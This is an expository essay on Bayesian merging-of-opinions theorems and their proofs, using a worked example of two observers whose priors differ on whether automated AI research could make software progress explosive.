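# Merging-of-opinions theorems and dogmatic priors about explosive AI feedback

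## The disagreement and how to state it in probabilities

In probability theory, opinions merge when people who start with different beliefs come to make the same forecasts after seeing the same data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known merging theorem in 1962. It guarantees merging between two observers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and agree from the start on which events are possible. Many real disputes violate or nearly violate that last condition because one party thinks an event could happen and the other gives it no chance or almost none.

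People disagree in this way about the future pace of artificial intelligence. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI developers now leave most of their programming to their own systems. If these systems also take over more of AI research, each improvement could enlarge the workforce that finds the next one. Some researchers think this feedback could become strong enough to make AI progress superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. Feedback that strong is called explosive. Other people consider explosive feedback almost impossible. Both groups see the same measurements of AI progress. Whether the data will bring them to agree depends on the probabilities each group started with, and in particular on how much probability, if any, the second group gave to explosive feedback.

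### Bayes' rule in odds and in logarithms

A Bayesian gives a hypothesis one probability before taking some data into account, the prior, and another afterwards, the posterior. For two rival hypotheses, the rule that connects them is shortest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Arbital's tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a traveller whose driver at the airport will be either Andrew or Betty, with even odds. The car is blue, which is half as probable with Betty as with Andrew. It is also already there when the traveller arrives, which is twice as probable with Betty, and it honks, which is four times as probable with her. If the three clues are independent, multiplying the even odds by these Bayes factors gives odds on Betty of 1 × ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, a probability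 of 80%.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a hypothesis with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and each observation adds the natural logarithm of its Bayes factor, measured in nats. For the traveller, the sum is 0 − 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 1.39, which is ln 4. Statisticians call the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence, and I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, rated the topic almost as important as probability itself. The log-odds scale shows how much evidence it takes to move a belief from one probability to another. Even odds are at 0, a 30% belief is at −0.85, a one-in-a-million belief is at −13.8, and probability zero is at minus infinity.

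Growth data come as a series of measurements, so a hypothesis about growth has to assign probabilities to the whole series. "AI progress is speeding up" has no Bayes factor until someone specifies how probable different data would be if it were true. They can do this by giving probabilities for the first measurement, then for the second given the first, for the third given the first two, and so on without end. Together these determine the probability of any finite run of measurements, so the hypothesis amounts to a single probability distribution over infinite sequences of measurements. An event is a set of such sequences. "The fifth measured doubling takes less than six months" and "doubling times shrink towards zero" are both events, but five measurements are enough to settle the first, while no finite number can settle the second.

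### From Good's argument to a growth law

Good also introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. Good thought it more probable than not that this would come within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

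Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument tacitly assumes the process repeats, with each system building a successor that is even better at building successors. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find or some part of the loop may become a bottleneck. Better machines would then keep coming, but at longer and longer intervals. The outcome depends on whether the systems' growing ability to build successors outweighs these obstacles, and comparing the two requires an equation.

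Most recent work borrows one from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 as a model of innovation in general. Research input S raises the level of software A at the rate

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · S^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add when they work at the same time; it falls below 1 if they duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. (Economists usually write β for b, which invites confusion, since β here stands for the feedback exponent defined below.)

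If S is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−b), so it falls as software improves, and steady growth requires ever more research. If S grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that rate. This ratio, r, is the returns to research, or the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research input. With r = 1.5 and a research input that doubles every two years, software quality doubles every 16 months.

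Full automation makes S depend on A. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI systems run. Doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research input rises in step with software. Chan and colleagues extend the assumption to gains in capability, where they concede that it is potentially questionable. Putting S proportional to A into the law gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−b) = A^β

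with β = λ − b. Since β is above zero exactly when λ exceeds b, growth accelerates exactly when r exceeds 1, a threshold that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives from the same model. But r fixes only the sign of β. The pair λ = 1, b = 0.5 and the pair λ = 0.2, b = 0.1 both give r = 2, yet β is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and the acceleration is correspondingly brisk or slow. In general each doubling takes 2^(−β) times as long as the one before.

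Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the three regimes with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. In this case β is below zero. If the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by 50% at every step, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. In this case β is above zero. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, β is zero and every doubling takes two months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Cunningham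 and colleagues call this a knife-edge, because any change in the exponent makes the doublings either speed up or slow down.

A fizzle can still be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Someone who denies explosive feedback therefore doesn't have to expect slow progress, because the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve.

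The law leaves out a good deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the benchmark model counts research in units of efficiency, so it doesn't distinguish between running more copies of a system and building a more capable one. Chan and colleagues observe that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not add up to one brilliant one. If so, gains in capability would count for more than the model allows. Their version also ignores shortages of computing power and data, which would slow growth. The exponents can also change over time, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that growth can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. These are reasons to doubt any particular forecast from the equation, but it still works well enough for stating precisely what two people disagree about.

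### Ann and Ben

Suppose two observers, Ann and Ben, watch how long each successive doubling of AI software takes. They consider two hypotheses. Under E (exponential), β = 0 and the true doubling time stays at 0.67 years, or eight months. Under X (explosive), β = 0.1 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.933 times as long as the last. Starting from the same 0.67 years, the doubling times under X are 0.67, 0.63, 0.58, 0.54, 0.51 and so on. The doubling time halves every ten doublings, and the infinite series sums to 0.67/(1 − 0.933) = 10 years.

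| Doublings completed | Software level, relative to the start | Years needed under E | Years needed under X | Next doubling under X, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousand | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.34 |
| 20 | about a million | 13.4 | 7.5 | 0.17 |
| 30 | about a billion | 20.1 | 8.8 | 0.08 |
| infinitely many | no limit | never | 10 | none |

X is mild for an explosive hypothesis. Chan and colleagues use a β of 0.39, at which each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Ord describes an even steeper model, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which every doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers who produce the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within four years.

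Real limits would end the sequence before the tenth year, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite quantity to appear then. A model like X can describe a long stretch of growth well and then fail, much as exponential growth describes the early part of an S-shaped curve. Eth and Davidson mention two physical limits: signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms. Ord adds the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from one system to its improved successor. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, infinitely many loops cannot fit into ten years, although growth may remain superexponential. Ann and Ben therefore have a finite supply of evidence, because X makes a distinctive prediction only for the doublings that happen before some limit takes effect.

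They also do not see the true doubling times. Measures of software progress are rough, so we assume that each observed value equals the true one multiplied by a random error, independent of the other errors and with the same spread throughout. Any finite run of measurements is then possible under both hypotheses, though seldom equally probable. The two are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes about half a month less under X than under E, a gap that a measurement error of 10% would obscure. By the fifth doubling, the gap is two months.

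With the errors included, E and X are each a probability distribution over whole sequences of doubling times, and a person's overall opinion is a weighted mixture of them. Ann gives explosive feedback a 30% chance. Writing P for her probabilities,

P = 0.3 X + 0.7 E

Ben's probabilities, Q, come in two versions. In the first, he gives X a probability of exactly zero, so Q = E. This is a dogmatic prior, which gives zero probability to a hypothesis someone else thinks possible. In the second, he gives X a probability of one in a million, so Q = 0.000001 X + 0.999999 E. This is a near-zero prior.

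Before any data arrive, the two Bens' probabilities differ by at most one in a million on any event. They would accept practically the same bets, and both would write 0% on a questionnaire that asks for whole percentages.

Evidence can separate a Ben who starts near zero from one who starts at zero. Suppose a run of measurements is a million times more probable under X than under E, which is 13.8 nats of evidence. Ann moves from 30% to 99.9998%. The Ben who started at one in a million moves to even odds. The dogmatic Ben, who started at zero, stays there because zero multiplied by any finite factor is still zero. He has to attribute the shrinking doubling times to measurement error, however long the run of errors has to be. The near-zero Ben needs a lot of evidence, and whether he gets it depends on how many doublings occur and how noisy they are.

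Good did not believe in God, but according to Gizmodo he gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data. If he had been 100 percent certain that God did not exist, not even God's appearance could have changed his mind.

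## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and its proof

The theorem is about the distance between two people's forecasts, so it needs a measure of that distance. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

‖P − Q‖ = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

It is 0 when the two people assign the same probability to every event, and 1 when one of them gives probability 1 to an event that the other gives probability 0. In the second case, their probability measures are mutually singular.

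The distance depends on how much of the future the forecasts cover. Suppose Ann is sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and Ben is sure that it is fair. For a single toss, the distance is 0.1. For two tosses it is 0.11, because Ann gives two heads a probability of 0.36 and Ben 0.25. For a hundred tosses it is about 0.7, the gap between their probabilities for at least 56 heads. For an endless series of tosses it is 1, since Ann is certain that the share of heads will tend to 60% and Ben that it will tend to 50%. The theorem concerns the whole future, the most demanding case. When they forecast AI progress, the distance between Ann and either version of Ben starts at 0.3, the gap between their probabilities that doubling times shrink towards zero.

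The theorem's condition is absolute continuity. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. If P is Ann's measure and Q is Ben's, this means that Ben rules out nothing that Ann thinks possible. The relation can hold in only one direction. If Ann thinks a die is ordinary and Ben is certain that it has no six, his measure is absolutely continuous with respect to hers, but not the reverse. When the relation holds in both directions, the two measures are mutually absolutely continuous.

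The condition holds in both directions for Ann and the near-zero Ben. Each gives positive weight to E and to X, so an event has probability zero for either person only if it has probability zero under both hypotheses. With the dogmatic Ben, the condition holds in only one direction. Ann considers possible everything that he does, but he rules out X, which she considers possible.

It is not enough for both people to think that every finite run of data is possible. Ann and Ben agree on this in the coin example, yet their measures are mutually singular. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, warn against trusting intuitions from finite cases. Giving equal probability to every outcome on a finite list rules nothing out, but a person who does the same for all runs of each length in an endless series of tosses is certain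 that half the tosses will be heads in the long run.

### The statement

After n observations, both people update on what they have seen and hold new probabilities for everything still to come. Write dₙ for the total variation distance between these two forecasts of the whole future. Blackwell and Dubins proved the following:

If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then dₙ tends to 0 with P-probability 1.

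So if Ben rules out nothing that Ann thinks possible, Ann is certain that their forecasts will merge. If their probability measures are mutually absolutely continuous, both are certain of it. When Ben is dogmatic, the theorem gives only him this certainty, because only his probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. The original statement also requires that conditional probabilities for the future exist, as they do for any series of ordinary numerical measurements.

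P can also be the process that really generates the data, with Q as the opinion of someone trying to learn about it. The theorem then implies that the learner's forecasts become accurate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a learner who observes ravens and has included the true process among the hypotheses. The learner's probability that all ravens are black, now and forever, converges to the probability that the true process gives this claim, although no finite number of black ravens could prove it. Similarly, if X is the true process and the doublings never stop, the near-zero Ben will end up forecasting as X does.

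The statistician L. J. Savage proved a forerunner of the theorem in 1954. He considered investigators who give nonzero probability to each of a finite list of rival hypotheses and see the same growing series of observations. In the long run, they almost certainly agree on which hypothesis is true. Blackwell and Dubins needed no list of hypotheses, and they compared forecasts of every future event. They generalised Blackwell's 1957 result that if a random number between 0 and 1 has a probability density, then to someone who has seen enough of its digits, the remaining digits are close to uniformly random.

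### A proof through the likelihood ratio

The original proof relies on the ratio

Zₙ = P(x₁, …, xₙ) / Q(x₁, …, xₙ)

which is how many times more probable the first n observations are under Ann's probabilities than under Ben's. (For measurements on a continuous scale, probability densities take the place of probabilities.) QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out an argument of this kind in full.

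Random digits make it easier to picture. Suppose Ann and Ben learn the decimal digits of a number x between 0 and 1, one at a time. Ben thinks all such numbers are equally likely. Ann thinks larger numbers are likelier and gives them a density of 2x. If the number begins 0.735, the ratio and the distance develop like this:

| Digits seen | Zₙ | dₙ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.017 |
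| 7, 3 | 1.47 | 0.0017 |
| 7, 3, 5 | 1.471 | 0.00017 |

Each digit confines x to an interval a tenth as wide as before, and Zₙ is the average of Ann's density over that interval. Her density is almost flat on a narrow interval, and Ben's is flat everywhere, so they make almost the same forecasts about the remaining digits. They never agree about how likely the earlier digits were, since Ann will always think that 7 was a more likely first digit than Ben did. The general proof shows that Zₙ converges for every pair of people who meet the condition, and that their forecasts are nearly the same once Zₙ has almost stopped changing.

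The ratio Zₙ is a martingale under Q, meaning that its expected next value, by Ben's probabilities, equals its present value. An observation y multiplies the ratio by P(y | past)/Q(y | past). To find the expected multiplier, Ben weights the multiplier for each possible y by Q(y | past). The weight cancels the denominator, and the remaining terms P(y | past) sum to 1.

Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero converges with probability 1. Zₙ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. If the fortune could keep swinging between 1 and 2 forever, an onlooker could buy a share in it at 1, sell at 2, wait for it to fall and buy again. The onlooker would then make steady profits from fair games, which is impossible.

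Absolute continuity ensures that there is a likelihood ratio Z for the complete infinite sequence, and Ann's probability for any event is the integral of Z over that event under Ben's probabilities. Zₙ is Ben's expectation of Z given the first n observations, and it converges to Z. In the digit example, Z is 2x. For Ann and the near-zero Ben, Z is 0.3/0.000001 = 300,000 if the sequence is of the kind that X produces, and about 0.7 if it is of the kind that E produces.

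The next step expresses the distance dₙ through this ratio. If f is the ratio of P's probability to Q's for each outcome, the total variation distance is half the Q-average of |f − 1|. For Ann and Ben's single toss, f is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, and half the average of 0.2 and 0.2 is 0.1, as before. For forecasts made after n observations, f is Z/Zₙ, the part of the final ratio that is still to come. This gives

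dₙ = (Ben's expectation of |Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations) / (2Zₙ)

The distance goes to zero if the numerator does and the denominator does not.

The denominator tends to 2Z. Ann gives probability zero to the event that Z = 0, because her probability for it is the integral of Z over that event, where Z is zero. So the denominator converges to a positive number with P-probability 1.

The numerator is Ben's expectation of the error |Z − Zₙ|. The error tends to zero, but its expectation might stay large because of very rare futures in which Z is enormous. To handle these futures, we choose a large number M and split Z into the part up to M and the excess above M.

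Ben's estimates of the part up to M converge to its true value. Let Wₘ be the largest error among his estimates from the m-th onwards. At any later time, his expected error is at most his expectation of Wₘ. Since Wₘ is at most M, this expectation is finite and converges to Wₘ over time. Wₘ in turn shrinks to zero as m grows, so the expected error for the part up to M converges to zero.

The excess adds at most twice Ben's current expectation of it, which tends to twice the true excess. So in the limit the numerator is at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M. This holds for every M, and Z is finite, so we can choose M larger than Z. The bound is then zero, and so is the limit.

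The argument about the numerator holds with Q-probability 1. By absolute continuity, it also holds with P-probability 1, because any event to which Ben gives probability zero also has probability zero for Ann. Together with the positive denominator, this proves the theorem. If the measures are mutually absolutely continuous, exchanging P and Q in the argument shows that opinions also merge with Q-probability 1.

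### A proof through betting

Miller and Sanchirico call the original proof elegant but unintuitive, and they offer another that needs nothing more advanced than a law of large numbers. They suppose that merging fails, which means that Ann gives a positive probability to the two forecasts differing by more than some fixed amount ε infinitely many times. Each time, they can pick an event that a finite number of further observations will decide, and to which Ann and Ben give probabilities p and q that differ by more than ε. If Ben's probability is higher, they take the opposite event, so that p exceeds q.

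They can now make a bet that both expect to gain from. If the event happens, Ben pays Ann (2 − p − q)/(p − q). If it does not, Ann pays Ben (p + q)/(p − q). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, Ben pays 9 or Ann pays 11. Ann expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 by her probabilities, and Ben expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 by his.

After each bet is settled, Ann and Ben bet again the next time they disagree by more than ε. Whatever the results of the earlier bets, Ann expects to gain 1 from each new bet, and so does Ben. The results are therefore uncorrelated, and no payment exceeds 2/ε, so a law of large numbers applies. If the disagreement never ends, Ann is certain that her average gain per bet will tend to 1, and Ben is certain that it will tend to −1. Ann gives positive probability to the event that the disagreement never ends and her average gain tends to 1, but Ben gives this event probability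 zero. Contrary to assumption, then, P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

The proof also shows how strong the condition is. Two people who meet it must agree about the limit of every long-run average on which either of them is certain, including the average winnings from any betting scheme. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that absolute continuity is hardly a weaker assumption than merging itself. They picture the data as a path through an endlessly branching tree, with each person's probabilities written at every fork. If two people filled in their trees independently, their probabilities would have no reason to become more alike at later forks, and Bayes' rule would not make them so.

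Ann and the near-zero Ben avoid this objection only because they consider the same two hypotheses and agree exactly on how probable each makes any data. Suppose Ben instead assigned his one-in-a-million probability to an explosive hypothesis with β = 0.2, while Ann kept hers at β = 0.1. The long-run trend in doubling times would distinguish the two exponents, and Ben would assign probability zero to the trend that Ann thinks 30% likely. Ann could then no longer rely on the theorem to be sure that their opinions would merge.

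### A coin of unknown bias

Most people who are unsure about a quantity such as β spread their probability over a range of values. QuantEcon gives an example in which two people watch the same coin tosses without knowing θ, the coin's chance of landing heads. One is skeptical about heads and has a Beta(1,8) prior, with density 8(1 − θ)⁷, while the other is optimistic and has the mirror-image prior Beta(8,1), with density 8θ⁷. Before the first toss, the skeptic gives heads a probability of 1/9, or 11%, and the optimist gives it 8/9, or 89%. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are (1 + k)/(9 + n) and (8 + k)/(9 + n). Both densities are positive for every θ between 0 and 1, so the two opinions are mutually absolutely continuous.

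The lecture simulates 600 tosses of a coin with θ = 0.65, of which 64.3% came up heads. By the end, the skeptic gives the next toss a 63.5% chance of heads and the optimist gives it 64.7%. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99, but only to 0.23, because they still disagree noticeably about events such as "the long-run share of heads is below 64%". Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses a coin to make the same distinction. Both people eventually learn the bias, but merging also requires their probabilities to become close for all future events at once.

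In this model dₙ equals the distance between the two people's posteriors for θ. It falls slowly because the posteriors narrow as they move closer together. After 600 tosses each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and their centres are 0.011 apart. As n grows, the gap between the centres shrinks like 1/n and the standard deviations shrink like 1/√n, so dₙ shrinks like their ratio, 1/√n. For a coin with θ = 0.65, dₙ is roughly 5.85/√n, so it takes about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01.

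The likelihood ratio also converges, but not to 1. After 600 tosses, the results are about 59 times as probable under the optimist's opinion as under the skeptic's, and this ratio is approaching a limit of 76. The optimist predicted the early tosses much better, but later tosses hardly increase the ratio.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to this run of tosses. With θ fixed at 0.65, the share of heads is certain to tend to exactly 0.65, but both people give that event probability zero, because a continuous density gives zero to any single value. Their forecasts still merge because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, both posteriors approach the same bell curve, centred on the observed share of heads. But neither person's forecasts merge with those of someone who knows that θ is 0.65. The distance from that person's forecasts stays at 1 forever, even though both people's probability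 of heads on the next toss tends to 0.65.

The theorem requires drawing θ at random from one of the two people's priors before tossing the coin. QuantEcon did this 80 times with the skeptic's prior. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000, when 68% of the runs were below 0.30. The slowest runs had a θ below 0.004. The optimist's prior density is very low there, so it takes a great many tosses to move the optimist's posterior down to those values.

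### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem guarantees that the distance tends to zero, but it gives no bound on how long the distance takes to fall below 0.1 or any other level. How long evidence takes to overcome a tiny prior has to be calculated separately.

The distance also doesn't have to fall steadily. X and E give mutually singular distributions over whole futures, so the distance between Ann and the near-zero Ben always equals the difference between their current probabilities for X. Suppose the data come from an explosion. Once they are a thousand times more probable under X than under E, Ann gives X 99.8% and Ben gives it 0.1%, so the distance has risen from 0.3 to 0.997, close to its maximum of 1. It falls to 0.5 when the factor reaches a million, and to 0.001 at a billion.

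Even the expected distance can rise. QuantEcon shows this with five possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 5. Ben gives each of them 20%. Ann gives them 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, so the distance between Ann and Ben is 0.200. They first learn whether the number is in the group {1, 2} or the group {3, 4, 5}. If it is 1 or 2, Ann is certain of 2 while Ben is evenly split, and the distance is 0.5. If it is 3, 4 or 5, the distance is 0.167. Ann gives these two cases 20% and 80%, so she expects a distance of 0.233 after the first piece of evidence. Ben's probabilities give an expectation of 0.300. When they learn the number, the distance drops to zero.

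Finally, the phrase "with P-probability 1" means that the guarantee is relative to Ann's own probabilities. If the actual sequence falls in a set to which she gives probability zero, the theorem does not cover it. Vovk (2023) makes this point in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, and adds that the theorem also does not apply to two forecasters who agree about nearly everything if each gives a probability of one in a million to some event that the other rules out.

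Vovk's own theorem drops both restrictions for observations with finitely many possible values. It introduces a bettor who stakes play money against both forecasters at their own odds, starting with one unit against each and never going into debt. Whenever the forecasts differ by more than a set amount, the bettor bets against both in a way that increases the product of the two capitals by at least a fixed factor, whatever the outcome. So on every possible sequence, either the forecasts converge or the bettor's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit. Unlimited winnings discredit that forecaster but do not make him change his forecasts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence either, which Vovk calls a big disadvantage.

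### Countable additivity

Both proofs assume that probabilities are countably additive. This means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for personal probability require this only for finitely many events. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni show in *Merging and Testing Opinions* (2014) that the theorem can fail for people who satisfy only those axioms.

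In their example, two people watch an endless series of zeros and ones. Ann is certain that every digit comes from a fair coin toss. Ben gives that a probability of one half, and gives the other half to the hypothesis that the tosses will stop at some point and every later digit will be zero. On this second hypothesis, he is certain that the tosses will stop, but he gives each particular stopping date a probability of zero. Finite additivity allows this opinion, but countable additivity forbids it, because the probabilities of all the dates would have to add up to one, and they add up to zero.

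Ben rules out nothing that Ann thinks possible, so P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Under his second hypothesis, the change has probability zero of having happened by any given date, so every finite run of digits is exactly as probable as under the first. The data therefore leave both hypotheses at one half. Ann remains certain that ones will keep appearing forever, Ben keeps giving this 50%, and the distance between their opinions never falls below one half. An opinion about AI could have the same form. Someone might be sure that progress will turn explosive one day, yet give probability zero to its doing so by any particular year. No record of steady growth could then count against the belief.

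Pomatto and colleagues also show that an opinion merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when it is not a mixture of two different opinions that agree on every finite run of data. All countably additive opinions meet this condition, and so do some others. The same property matters for testing experts. If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, an ignorant expert can randomize the announcement so as to pass, with high probability, any test that an honest and informed expert could expect to pass. But an ignorant expert cannot cheat some tests if experts may announce only opinions with the merging property.

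## What happens when one observer gives zero probability

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assures the dogmatic Ben, but not Ann, that their forecasts will merge. She has reason to doubt it, because no data can move him. Once some data have arrived, his probability for X is

(his prior for X × the probability of the data under X) / his overall probability of the data

His prior for X is zero, so the fraction is zero as long as the denominator is positive. Updating in many small steps doesn't change this, because each posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

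The denominator stays positive because measurement errors make every finite run of data possible under E. Suppose the errors are about 10% and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under X, the eleventh doubling takes half as long as the first. Ben gives a probability of about two in a trillion to a measurement that short or shorter. He would be astonished to see it, but he could still apply Bayes' rule.

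Ben could not maintain his belief like this if the measurements were exact. E would predict exactly 0.67 years every time, so a second reading of 0.63 would have probability zero for him. Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero, which would leave him with no posterior, and he would have to find new probabilities in some other way. A dogmatic prior can survive any amount of data only if the data are noisy enough that they never contradict it outright.

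### Finite records and infinite sequences

Ann and the dogmatic Ben agree that every finite record is possible but disagree about which infinite sequences are. QuantEcon calls the first kind of agreement local absolute continuity. It holds if, for every n, Ben gives positive probability to whatever Ann thinks possible in the first n observations. Full absolute continuity implies local absolute continuity, but the converse is false.

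The two differ because of how E and X separate as the record grows. With errors of 10%, the total variation distance between their forecasts is 0.27 for the first two doublings, 0.94 for the first five, and about five billionths short of 1 for the first ten. It stays below 1 for any finite number of doublings and equals 1 only for an endless series.

To prove this, we need an event that is certain under X and has probability zero under E. The long-run slope of the doubling times on a logarithmic scale supplies one. The logarithm of the k-th measurement is

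ln 0.67 − (k − 1) β ln 2 + error

When we divide this by k and let k grow, the first term vanishes, and so does the error, because its spread is fixed. This leaves −β ln 2, so with probability 1 the slope tends to 0 under E and to −0.069 under X. The event "the slope tends to −0.069" therefore has probability 1 under X and 0 under E, which makes E and X mutually singular. The same argument applies to any two different values of β.

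Ann gives this event a probability of 30% and Ben gives it zero. No finite number of measurements can settle which of them is right, because the trend could always change later. So Ben never has to admit that he has seen something he considered impossible.

A zero prior for a hypothesis does not always prevent merging. Suppose Ann's alternative to E were that doubling times shrink for ten doublings and then return to eight months for good. The two hypotheses differ on only ten measurements, and if the data are noisy, any event that is possible under one is possible under the other. If Ben gave Ann's alternative zero probability, it would stay at zero forever, but his forecasts would still merge with hers after the ten doublings. Merging fails when Ben gives zero probability to an event in the data that Ann thinks possible, such as a particular long-run slope.

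### Absolute continuity is necessary

Kalai and Lehrer (1994), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, proved the converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If Ann is certain that her forecasts will merge with Ben's, and they share their evidence, then P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Sharing evidence means that they see the same data and that Ben gives positive probability to every finite record Ann thinks possible, so that he can update on whatever she learns. If Ben is certain that a die has no six and Ann thinks it is ordinary, they do not share evidence, because Ben has no posterior if a six comes up.

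To see why the converse holds, suppose Ann gives positive probability to some event A and Ben gives it zero. Ben's probability for A stays at zero. Ann is certain that her probability for A will approach 1 if A is true, provided that the data eventually determine whether it is. So if A is true, the gap between their probabilities for A approaches 1, and the total variation distance is at least as large as this gap. Since Ann gives A positive probability, she cannot be certain that their opinions will merge.

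Pomatto and colleagues show that the converse also holds for opinions that satisfy only Savage's axioms and may lack countable additivity. For such opinions, they define absolute continuity more strictly, so that whenever Ben's probabilities for a sequence of events shrink to zero, Ann's must too. Agreement about what is possible is still necessary for merging here, but it is no longer always sufficient.

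### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Ann does not think Ben is certain to be wrong. She gives E, which he accepts, a probability of 70%. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove a theorem for such cases of partial agreement. They begin by splitting Ann's opinion into two parts:

P = δ Pᵃ + (1 − δ) Pˢ

Here Pᵃ is a probability measure absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is a probability measure mutually singular with Q. The Lebesgue decomposition theorem guarantees that such a split exists for any P and Q. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1, and Nielsen and Stewart call it the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

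Their Consensus-or-Polarization Law applies if Ann and Ben share evidence in the sense above and the data eventually settle every event in question. Then

P(dₙ tends to 0) = δ and P(dₙ tends to 1) = 1 − δ

The two probabilities add up to 1, so Ann must give probability zero to every other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging up and down forever.

When Ben is dogmatic, Q = E. In Ann's mixture of 0.7 E and 0.3 X, Pᵃ is E, Pˢ is X and δ is 0.7. She gives a 70% chance that their forecasts will merge and a 30% chance that their disagreement will become total and never end. If Ben instead starts at one in a million, no part of P is singular with respect to Q, so δ is 1 and Ann is certain that their forecasts will merge.

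The distance between Ann's and the dogmatic Ben's opinions always equals Ann's current probability for X, because Ben gives X zero probability and the two hypotheses are mutually singular. The table below compares both versions of Ben at several strengths of evidence.

| How many times more probable the data are under X than under E | Ann's probability for X | Distance from the near-zero Ben | Distance from the dogmatic Ben |
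|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 1 (no data yet) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 0.5 | 0.999998 |
| 1,000,000,000 | almost 1 | 0.001 | almost 1 |

If growth is exponential, the two Bens behave alike, and Ann soon agrees with either of them. If growth is explosive, the Bens still look alike when the evidence favors explosive growth by a factor of a thousand, so someone who saw only that much evidence could not tell which Ben had given it zero probability.

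The dogmatic Ben remains certain that he and Ann will merge, no matter how much data he sees. Even in the middle of an explosion, with Ann at 99.8% and rising, he gives probability 1 to later measurements bringing her back to E. Each short doubling surprises him, but he still expects the next ones to take eight months.

### Why there are only two outcomes

In their proof, Nielsen and Stewart treat P as though a biased coin had chosen the process behind the data. The data come from Pᵃ with probability δ and from Pˢ with probability 1 − δ.

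In the first case, the data come from Pᵃ. We can compare Ann and Ben with a third observer who believed in Pᵃ from the start. Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to both P and Q, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the third observer's forecasts merge with both Ann's and Ben's. The distance between Ann's and Ben's forecasts is at most the sum of their distances from the third observer's, so it tends to zero.

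If the data come from Pˢ, let the third observer believe in Pˢ instead. Ann's forecasts merge with this observer's because Pˢ is part of her mixture. Ben's do not, because some event has probability 1 under Pˢ and probability 0 for him. Updating changes neither probability, so his distance from the third observer is always 1. Ann's distance from the third observer approaches 0, so her distance from Ben approaches 1.

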